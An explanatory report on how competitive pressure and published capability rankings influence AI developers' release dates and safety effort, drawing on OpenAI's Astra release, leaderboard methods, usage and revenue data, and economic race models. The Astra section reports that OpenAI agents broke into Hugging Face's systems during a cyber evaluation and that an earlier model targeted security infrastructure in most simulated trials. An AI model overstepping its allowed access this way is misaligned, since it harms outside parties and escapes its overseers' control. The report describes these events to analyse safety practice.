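# How competition and published capability rankings affect AI developers' release and safety decisions

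## What does a developer decide when it releases a model?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text, code and images and then offers for many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software. The companies that train and release these models, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese firms. For each new model, a developer decides when it is ready, who gets it first, and how much work to do on its dangers before release. The developer's safety effort is the time, computing power and staff it devotes to finding and reducing those dangers. This effort slows the developer down and sometimes reduces the model's performance, while rivals prepare their own models and public websites rank the models from best to worst.

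### From a trained model to a release

A release makes a model available outside the company, either to the general public or to a limited group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a convenient example of the steps involved because the company published several accounts as it prepared the release. Those accounts come from OpenAI itself, and the model needed stricter precautions than any the company had released before.

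After training a model, a developer tests how well it codes, reasons or uses tools. At the same time, the developer tests what harm the model could do, whether a malicious user directs it or it oversteps its instructions. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules from December 2023 which, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), determines the safeguards a model needs before deployment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan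 and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal alone.

The finding affected Astra's development long before any user had the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its testing, pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it target a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it developed a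 complete attack on each. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

A developer also decides which safeguards to add. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and added separate programs that check for abuse and monitoring that can stop a task midway. In OpenAI's test on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test was based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of the simulated trials, while Astra never did.

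Limited access and full release usually appear as the last two steps, but for Astra they overlapped. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features and that a general version would follow soon. OpenAI released the general version two days later, on 3 September, together with its *Safety overview* (2026). The broad release came less than four weeks after the first public warning.

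### Where safety trades against time

A developer can move faster at each of these steps by doing less, most obviously in testing. Each additional test requires staff and takes days, but a dangerous ability that a short test misses won't trigger any safeguards.

The developer has to decide when to stop improving a model's safeguards. If the model refuses 91.5% of attempts, other layers of safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Another round of training might close part of that gap, but it would delay the release again. Strict safeguards also make the product worse. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no visible connection to security.

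A developer can publish its safety report before the release, with it, or some time afterwards. OpenAI promised to publish the details of Astra's tests at launch in a system card, the document in which a developer sets out a model's evaluations and risks. Under that timetable, the public had two days to read a summary before the model was in general use, but no time to read the full document. The developer also decides who gets access first. A small group of testers can find problems while few people can exploit them, whereas a wide release brings in users and revenue sooner.

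Caution about one model can also delay later ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treated internal development and testing as risks in themselves. OpenAI had paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Throughout, OpenAI stood to gain from the release while also writing the rules and judging whether the model met them.

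*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, describes what developers can lose by developing AI responsibly. Responsible development takes money and time. It can lower performance, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car, or rule out a lucrative product altogether. It may also forfeit a first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in market share or progress from releasing before rivals. The first developer to release can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers, and can make it harder for users to switch.

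Askell and colleagues argue from economic theory and from other industries. Their weakest premise is that developers gain an advantage by being first. Late entrants can build on the leader's research and learn from its customers, and some business scholars hold that entering late is often more profitable. If being first brings little advantage, developers have little reason to rush. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which the first-mover advantage is at least moderate.

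### Three kinds of published ranking

Whether a developer counts as first depends partly on who is measuring. A capability ranking is a published list of models ordered by performance, as measured by test scores, users' votes, or a composite of many tests.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* ranks models by test score and plots the score against the cost per task. The test puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments and requires it to adapt. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it has selected, while under the Provider Adapter harness it also keeps its reasoning and a condensed record of long conversations. Scores from different harnesses therefore can't be compared fairly. Human performance is the baseline for such tests, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026)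 reports that at least two untrained volunteers solved each task in the previous version, ARC-AGI-2.

Arena, a website that used to go by the name LMArena, ranks by votes. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, the user picks the better answer, and only then do the names appear. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The method looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, on the assumption that the chance of model i beating model j depends only on the gap between their ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ. On the customary chess scale,

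P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon ranked first and second, with 1,527 and 1,520 points. By the formula, a 7-point lead means that voters would prefer Carbon to Argon about 51 times in 100. Even the fifteenth-ranked model, 34 points behind Carbon, would win about 45 in 100 comparisons with it. The order at the top is also uncertain, because the 7-point lead is smaller than the margin of error reported for Carbon alone in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the ranking.

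Developers enter both released and unreleased models in Arena. The unreleased ones appear under codenames, often in several variants, and a score becomes public only if the developer releases that model and it meets Arena's rules. LMArena has claimed that users' votes have changed how laboratories train their models and which ones they release. If so, rankings would directly affect release decisions, but the claim comes from a company that earns its money by selling evaluations to those laboratories.

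Composite indices combine many tests into one score. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Raschka cites Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories and 26.0 overall, their average allowing for rounding. The weights are a choice, and with 40% on knowledge work and 20% on each of the others, the same model would score 29.0. Version 4.3, released in September 2026, had different categories and uneven weights, with 30% for agents and 20% for coding, so a model's rank can change between versions even when the model stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does not use fixed weights in its Capabilities Index. For each test, it fits a curve that relates the expected score to one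 general scale of capability, which keeps old and new models comparable even after the older tests have become too easy.

Safety work does little to raise a developer's position in these rankings. In the Intelligence Index, one evaluation with a 5% weight gives no credit for a task if the model violates a guardrail, and another 5% of the score depends on how rarely a model invents facts. None of the index's nine evaluations measures how well a model resists misuse. Arena lists an "Alignment Index", but on a separate leaderboard from its text ranking.

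### How the rewards divide

The value of a place in a ranking depends on how users, revenue and funding are divided among developers. In a rank-based contest, rewards depend only on the order of finish, not the size of the lead. A winner-takes-all market is the extreme case, in which the top developer receives all or nearly all of the rewards. Rewards can also be proportional to quality, so that a slightly better model earns slightly more. The table splits 100 units among three developers in each of these three ways. The rank-based prizes of 60, 30 and 10 are arbitrary.

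| Division of 100 units | A (quality 40) | B (quality 35) | C (quality 25) | B, if its quality rises to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| By rank | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| In proportion to quality | 40 | 35 | 25 | 39 |

Six points of quality are worth 100 units to developer B under winner-takes-all, 30 under the rank rule and about 4 under the proportional rule. If B would give up those six points by spending another month on safety work, the last column shows how much that month would lose it under each rule. If developer A raised its quality from 40 to 60 while the others stayed the same, it would gain 10 units under the proportional rule and nothing under the other two.

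Actual contests are less clear-cut, because the better model does not always win. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe developers who invest in several capabilities at once and whose reward is their average chance of beating a rival:

uᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) · Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − cᵢ

Here N is the number of developers, θᵢₖ is developer i's ability in area k, wₖ is the weight of that area, and cᵢ is the cost of the investment; the first sum runs over all rivals j. The function σ turns a lead into a chance of winning between 0 and 1. Its steepness is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises that chance. With three developers and a single capability, the rewards approach 1, ½ and 0 when σ is very steep, so that only rank matters, while all three developers receive about ½ whatever they do when σ is nearly flat.

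Raman and colleagues' theory is about where developers invest. Its formula does not include safety, and it does not assume that developers literally aim at a public leaderboard. The researchers also examined data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and found that developers improved more in the categories where they trailed their competitors. This could be because developers chase rank, or because they find it easier to catch up than to break new ground.

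The table also shows the contest as a single event. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no endpoint, with companies competing to gain a lead and then keep it. In that case, they face pressure to hurry with every model, especially while the gap between them is small.

### Harm to the developer and harm to everyone else

If a release goes wrong, the developer can lose customers, damage its reputation, and face lawsuits and tighter regulation. These risks give any company a reason to take care, and Askell and colleagues argue that in most industries this incentive is a large part of what keeps products safe. They think it is weaker for AI because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and so cannot pay more for a safer one.

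Other harm falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues cite a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. The break-in at Hugging Face was also harm of this kind, and it happened during an evaluation, with no customer involved. A developer has no financial reason to consider such harm unless the law or public anger would cost it money.

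An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer's interests can differ from society's. Suppose that another month of testing lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, that the developer would lose 200 units in the accident and everyone else 2,000, and that the delay reduces the developer's reward by 10 units. The delay lowers the developer's expected loss by 2 units, so a developer that considers only its profit releases now. But the delay lowers the combined expected loss of the developer and the public by 22 units, more than twice the lost reward. If each developer reasons this way because its rivals do, the result is a race to the bottom in which all of them cut their safety effort and none improves its position.

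Askell and colleagues use a company that cares only about profit as a worst case. They consider this implausible, since the people who run, fund and work for these companies care about what their products do. OpenAI's delays over Astra could reflect such concern, but they could equally reflect fear for its reputation after Hugging Face.

In the example, the developer lost 10 units by delaying, and competition affects the size of that loss. A month's delay might lose a developer the entire prize if it has a close rival in a winner-takes-all market, but very little if rewards are proportional. In the proposed explanation, the division of rewards sets the value of each place in the ranking. A developer's current position then determines how much of that value a delay would put at risk, and the amount at risk influences its safety effort and release date. This explanation fails if users and investors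 ignore rankings, or if a developer's own rules require it to hold a model back however much it would lose by waiting.

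## How much does the leading developer win in users and funding?

A leading developer can gain users, revenue and investment, though its advantage may be large in one and small in another. Economists say a market tips when a lead keeps growing by itself until one company has nearly all the customers. If developers expect their market to tip, a small lead is worth a great deal to them even if it earns little today.

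The evidence is uneven. The best usage data come from a single online marketplace. OpenAI's revenue figures come mostly from unnamed sources. Anthropic's come from the company itself, including its prospectus for a public share offering, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and from press accounts of the prospectus.

### Why a lead might grow by itself

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of first-mover advantage before modeling when developers deploy. One is user data. People's prompts and corrections show a developer where its model fails, especially on rare requests it did not foresee. The developer trains on them, the improved model attracts more users, and those users supply more data. Another is faster research, because a developer whose internal models are the best at programming can use them to build its next model sooner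 than its rivals can. Customers also find it hard to leave once an AI agent has learned their habits or become part of their other software.

A developer can use a model internally in the research loop without releasing it, and can keep testing the model's safety in the meantime, although internal use has its own risks.

Investors can widen a lead by backing the developer in front, because computing power is too expensive to rent on a large scale without their money. Anthropic, for example, has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Yeni Şafak's account of the prospectus.

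Rivals can also catch up, for instance by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers). Whether the market tips depends on whether feedback or imitation is stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is four months ahead. If feedback adds 10% to the lead with each generation of models and imitation removes 30%, the lead shrinks to 1.3 months after five generations. If the percentages are swapped, it grows to ten months.

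### How long developers stay in front

So far, imitation seems to have kept developers from holding the lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4, at just over three months.

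In some of those changes, a developer overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 times that the lead passed from one laboratory to another since GPT-4's release, or roughly once every three months since early 2024. A developer therefore tends to lead for longer than any one of its models does.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's edge on the index has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-takes-all. The time lag is better evidence than those percentages, because the index has no natural zero, so a percentage difference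 in scores has no clear meaning.

This turnover is evidence against strong tipping so far, but the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer might be further ahead with a model it has not released. Short leads can also make delays matter more, because a developer that spends an extra month on testing would lose more than half of a seven-week lead.

### Who uses which model

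In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined daily usage figures for 2025 from OpenRouter with data on firms that use models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They measured usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that developers count to bill for use of their models.

The largest developer on OpenRouter had between 25% and 50% of usage during the year, and the second largest had between 15% and 30%. The leading developer kept changing. Anthropic reached 50% early in the year, Google rose just above 40% by midyear, and xAI gained a large share from late August. The ten most used models in December had about 60% of all usage that month. They had about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them was released.

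Most of this usage went to models that scored below the best on tests, and for many tasks a cheaper model was good enough. Demirer and colleagues matched the models to their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on a scale from 0 to 1. In December the best available model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less.

Usage was more concentrated within particular kinds of work. The researchers measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Programming, health and marketing fell between 3,000 and 5,000, roughly the level for two or three equal developers. Translation was the most concentrated category, at close to 8,000, which would require one developer to have nearly 90% of usage. Top capability seems to matter little for translation,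 however, since people used some of the weakest models for it and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens.

A leader also gains less if customers divide their work among several models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter from January to April 2025, found that four popular apps each used several models. In two coding apps, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro second. But an app's mix may combine the choices of many people who each prefer one model.

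In the Azure data, which follow individual firms, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mostly experimenting. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm that used several models may still have used only one developer's models.

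### How usage responds to a new release

The closest thing to a direct test is to track usage before and after a developer releases a model. Demirer and colleagues did this for six releases on OpenRouter, plotting daily usage of the new model and the five most popular models at the time for 20 days before and after each release. This is an interrupted time series design, so attributing a sudden change to the release means assuming that nothing else of similar importance happened in those weeks.

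| Release in 2025 | Capability at launch | Change in usage of other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At the frontier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one; rivals barely moved |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Above Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by a similar amount but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Below the frontier, fast and cheap | No clear fall; total usage grew |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Below the frontier, fast and cheap | Little or no visible fall |
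| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At the frontier | DeepSeek Chat V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, with no sharp break |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fast and cheap, for coding | No change in trend |

Anthropic's two releases mostly drew users from its own older models. In a winner-takes-all market, a new frontier model should draw them from rivals. The most successful release was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which won a huge share of usage within a week. xAI had subsidised its price and made deals with coding apps, one of which offered it free. Rivals' shares fell because total usage grew, but their own usage changed little.

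Fradkin gives another example of demand that did not follow test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more users on OpenRouter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% without its reasoning mode, against 72.9%) and cost more ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25). Its users may have valued qualities that the benchmark did not measure, stayed out of habit, or stayed because their coding tools worked best with Claude.

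Models' prices are only loosely related to their capability. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that one more point on the Intelligence Index (on its usual 100-point scale) was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, but the score alone accounted for only a tenth of the variation in prices.

None of these studies separates the effect of rank from the effect of quality. A better model usually ranks higher from the day it comes out, and its price and publicity differ too. To isolate the effect of rank, a researcher could study cases where the order changed but the models did not, such as when a composite index adopts new weights, or compare first- and second-place models with almost equal scores.

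OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its customers were spending just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that companies' spending on access to models had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. OpenRouter does not record use of consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and nearly half its recent usage was for programming. It also makes switching easy, so its data probably understate how firmly customers elsewhere are tied to one developer. Within those limits, the data show a market with a few large developers and frequent changes of leader, where a model can win many users without ranking first.

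### Revenue is more concentrated than usage

Customers pay very different prices for tokens, so a developer can lead in revenue without leading in usage. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, Yeni Şafak reported. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest backers, argues that tokens are the better guide to long-term leadership, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. He says OpenAI's lower prices are increasing its share of tokens.

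Revenue also provides the clearest case of a challenger passing an established leader. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $30 billion by the end of that year, so OpenAI's was more than twice Anthropic's, but Anthropic overtook it within months.

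The table shows quarterly revenue in 2026. OpenAI's figures come from press reports based on unnamed sources. Anthropic reported its own third-quarter figure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The split between Anthropic's first two quarters is calculated from its third-quarter figure, the growth rate of 47%, and the first-half total of $16.3 billion in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. None of these figures comes from audited annual accounts.

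| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | about 4.8 | 46% |
| Second | 6.7 | about 11.5 | 63% |
| Third | 10.0 | about 17.0 | 63% |

The two companies count revenue differently, which makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The difference can be large. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, but later reports put it at about $50 billion. *From Bad To Worse* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a reposted commentary and a weak source, attributes the gap between these two estimates to partners' gross revenue.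 *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure as $81 billion, which is 62% more than $50 billion but only 16% more than $70 billion.

A successful model can raise revenue quickly. Freedom Bunker describes a Wall Street Journal chart, based on OpenRouter data, showing how businesses divided their spending between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenAI had also cut its prices sharply in July, so the model's quality cannot explain the whole rise.

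The effect of the next release, GPT-6.2, is harder to interpret. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. These figures come from unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Those people largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* dates the release to 17 November, when most of the flat period had already passed. OpenAI also mistakenly undercharged most users for the new models at launch.

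Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus came from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped releasing models would therefore be taking a serious risk, though it would not necessarily lose 80% of its revenue, because many customers move from one Claude model to the next and might have stayed with the older one.

The leader earns well over half of the two companies' combined revenue, but the other still took in $10 billion in a quarter. The two also switched places within a year, which is hard to reconcile with a market that had already tipped toward one company. The comparison leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, so it cannot show how concentrated the whole market is.

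### Investors back more than one developer

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most of any to date. Asianet Newsable put the company's market value at $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading. OpenAI's latest private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, after the company had lowered both its target valuation and the size of the round. Gupta reports that the round shrank from about $30 billion to about $20 billion.

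These events only partly fit the idea that the leading developer attracts more money. Anthropic's value was about 1.4 times OpenAI's, while its third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. OpenAI also said it ended that quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. It needs investors more than Anthropic does, because its adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, compared with an operating loss of $567 million at Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* takes OpenAI's loss from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw and Anthropic's from the company's disclosure.

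The timing of OpenAI's reduced funding round suggests that investors look at revenue more than at the reception of the latest model. By Freedom Bunker's account, OpenAI reduced the round at the end of October, weeks after its successful GPT-6 launch but also after reports that its revenue was $50 billion rather than $70 billion. Investors had become more nervous about AI companies in general by then, so this one case isn't conclusive.

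An event study could help by comparing a company's share price around a release with the price expected from the wider market's movements, but there is little data yet. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, OpenAI's are not listed, and the share prices of Google and Meta depend on their other, much larger businesses. The available evidence suggests only that the leader raises money on better terms, while its closest rival can still raise tens of billions.

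### What developers expect to win

A developer choosing a release date considers future rewards, which may be divided among developers quite differently from today's. Anthropic's prospectus contains two conflicting expectations about this. The company warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow, which would leave developers selling near-identical products at falling prices. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's business plan depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

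Both expectations could be correct if leads are temporary now and the research loop becomes much stronger later. A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what managers believe, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits and also want investors to believe in a large prize. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic also admitted in the same document that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

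Spending is better evidence, because developers lose money if they are wrong. Anthropic has committed to spend $417 billion, nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Both companies must expect enormous growth, though they may expect to share the market with other developers. The contracts also increase the losses from falling behind, since Anthropic must pay most of what it has committed even if its customers leave.

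Even a small perceived chance that the market will tip permanently to one developer can change a developer's decision about delaying a release. Suppose another month of testing would lose a developer 10 units of reward in today's market. If the developer also thinks the delay lowers its chance of a permanent monopoly by one percentage point, and values that monopoly at 2,000 units, its expected loss rises from 10 units to 30.

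## Does a larger prize for being first reduce safety?

A larger prize increases what a developer loses with each month of delay, but it doesn't necessarily reduce safety. Hurrying also raises the chance of a disaster that would lose the developer the prize, and its rivals adjust to whatever it does. Economists and AI researchers study this with formal models in which each developer picks the safety effort or release date that suits it best, given the others' choices. The choices form a Nash equilibrium when no developer would gain by changing only its own.

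The argument that larger prizes reduce safety depends almost entirely on these models, whose results follow from their assumptions. None of them measures how real developers behave.

### A race in which safety lowers the score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a model that later authors still build on. Several developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so more safety means a lower score. The developer with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level determines the probability of disaster, because the other developers never finish.

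In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. They call e the enmity between developers, but it also measures how much more a developer gets from its own success than from a rival's. A developer doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 the race is winner-takes-all, and a rival's success is as bad for the developer as a disaster.

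Suppose that the developers know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the nearest laggard by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the laggard has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI is then safe with probability s, so the laggard expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and expects about s − Δ.

The laggard has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's own expected payoff from winning is s, so it wants as much safety as it can have without inviting the laggard to overtake. It therefore chooses

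s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The laggard expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it stays behind and also 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the laggard would expect 0.32 from staying behind and 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose the race.

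A larger prize for being first raises e and reduces the leader's safety. The table applies the formula to three leads.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Safety at e = 0.3 | Safety at e = 0.6 | Safety at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

A leader that is far enough ahead can maintain full safety unless the prize is very unequal, but one with a close rival cuts safety at every prize in the table.

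To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and μ. With n developers, the average gap between the best and the second best is μ/(n + 1). If μ is less than e, the leader never reaches full safety, and the chance of disaster is on average 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). At μ = 0.5 and e = 1, that is 83% with two developers and 92% with five, because the average gap shrinks as the number of developers grows. Lowering e to 0.6 reduces these risks to 72% and 86%. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and a developer gains little by skimping on safety. These results change if developers don't know each other's capabilities.

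The percentages themselves mean little because they depend on the model's assumptions that a developer can drop all safety, that doing so makes disaster certain, and that each unit of safety given up adds one unit of capability. The direction of the effect depends less on these assumptions. The lead changes often among real developers, which suggests a small Δ, but nobody knows how to convert a lead on a capability index into the model's units.

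### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning is never worse than a disaster, and a disaster is no worse for a developer than losing a winner-takes-all race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that developers may keep racing even when the prize has a negative expected value. In their model, developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the human level. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe for everyone.

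As the number of developers grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of developers, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

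Suppose two developers are racing to build AGI, with a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and the winner would gain 60 from a safe AGI. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4. A developer that drops out while its rival continues expects −40, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it expects −22. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give each of them 0, but neither can bring that about alone.

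*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same effect using investment theory. It starts from the standard result that companies should delay a costly, irreversible investment when a mistake would be expensive. In a race to AGI, the expected damage from a shared catastrophe is the same whether a developer moves or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice, but the fear of coming second still does. In the example, the 40 units of expected damage count equally against moving and waiting.

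The damage cancels out only if the developer's participation hardly changes the risk. If the rival would slow down without the developer in the race, so that staying in raised the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 60%, the developer would expect −48 from racing and would do better to drop out. The argument therefore applies best to a developer that believes its rivals will go just as fast without it. A developer that overestimates its rivals' determination may race unnecessarily.

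Extra resources, such as more computing power for every developer, always bring AGI closer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but their effect on its danger changes sign at the critical number. With few developers, more resources make AGI safer when it arrives. With many, they make it more dangerous. One way to understand this is to ask why a developer hurries or holds back, apart from wanting to beat its rivals:

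- Below the critical number, AGI is worth having, so a developer also hurries in order to have it sooner. When everyone has more resources, AGI is coming soon anyway, so this reason weakens and more of the extra money can go to safety.
- Above the critical number, AGI is a bad gamble, which gives a developer a reason to hold back and put it off. More resources all round weaken that reason too, because one developer's restraint then buys less time, and the extra money goes to speed.

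If this is right, a limit on computing power would backfire in a market with two or three developers and help in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not say how many real companies the critical number corresponds to, so a government can't use their result to determine which situation it is in.

The model also offers an explanation for the apparent hypocrisy of AI company heads who have warned of catastrophe and asked for regulation while spending billions on faster development. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a company may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because it would relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

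Whether more competitors always make things worse is less certain. A year earlier, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the player with the loosest restrictions sets the risk of catastrophe for all of them. If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability

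xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where x is a technology's strength and α is the contest's decisiveness. When N players are equally strong, one that becomes 1% stronger raises its chance of winning by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. At α = 1 this is 0.25 points with two players and 0.16 with five. A reckless move is less likely to change the winner in a large field, while the loss from a catastrophe stays the same, so two rivals are the most dangerous number if the prize is small compared with that loss.

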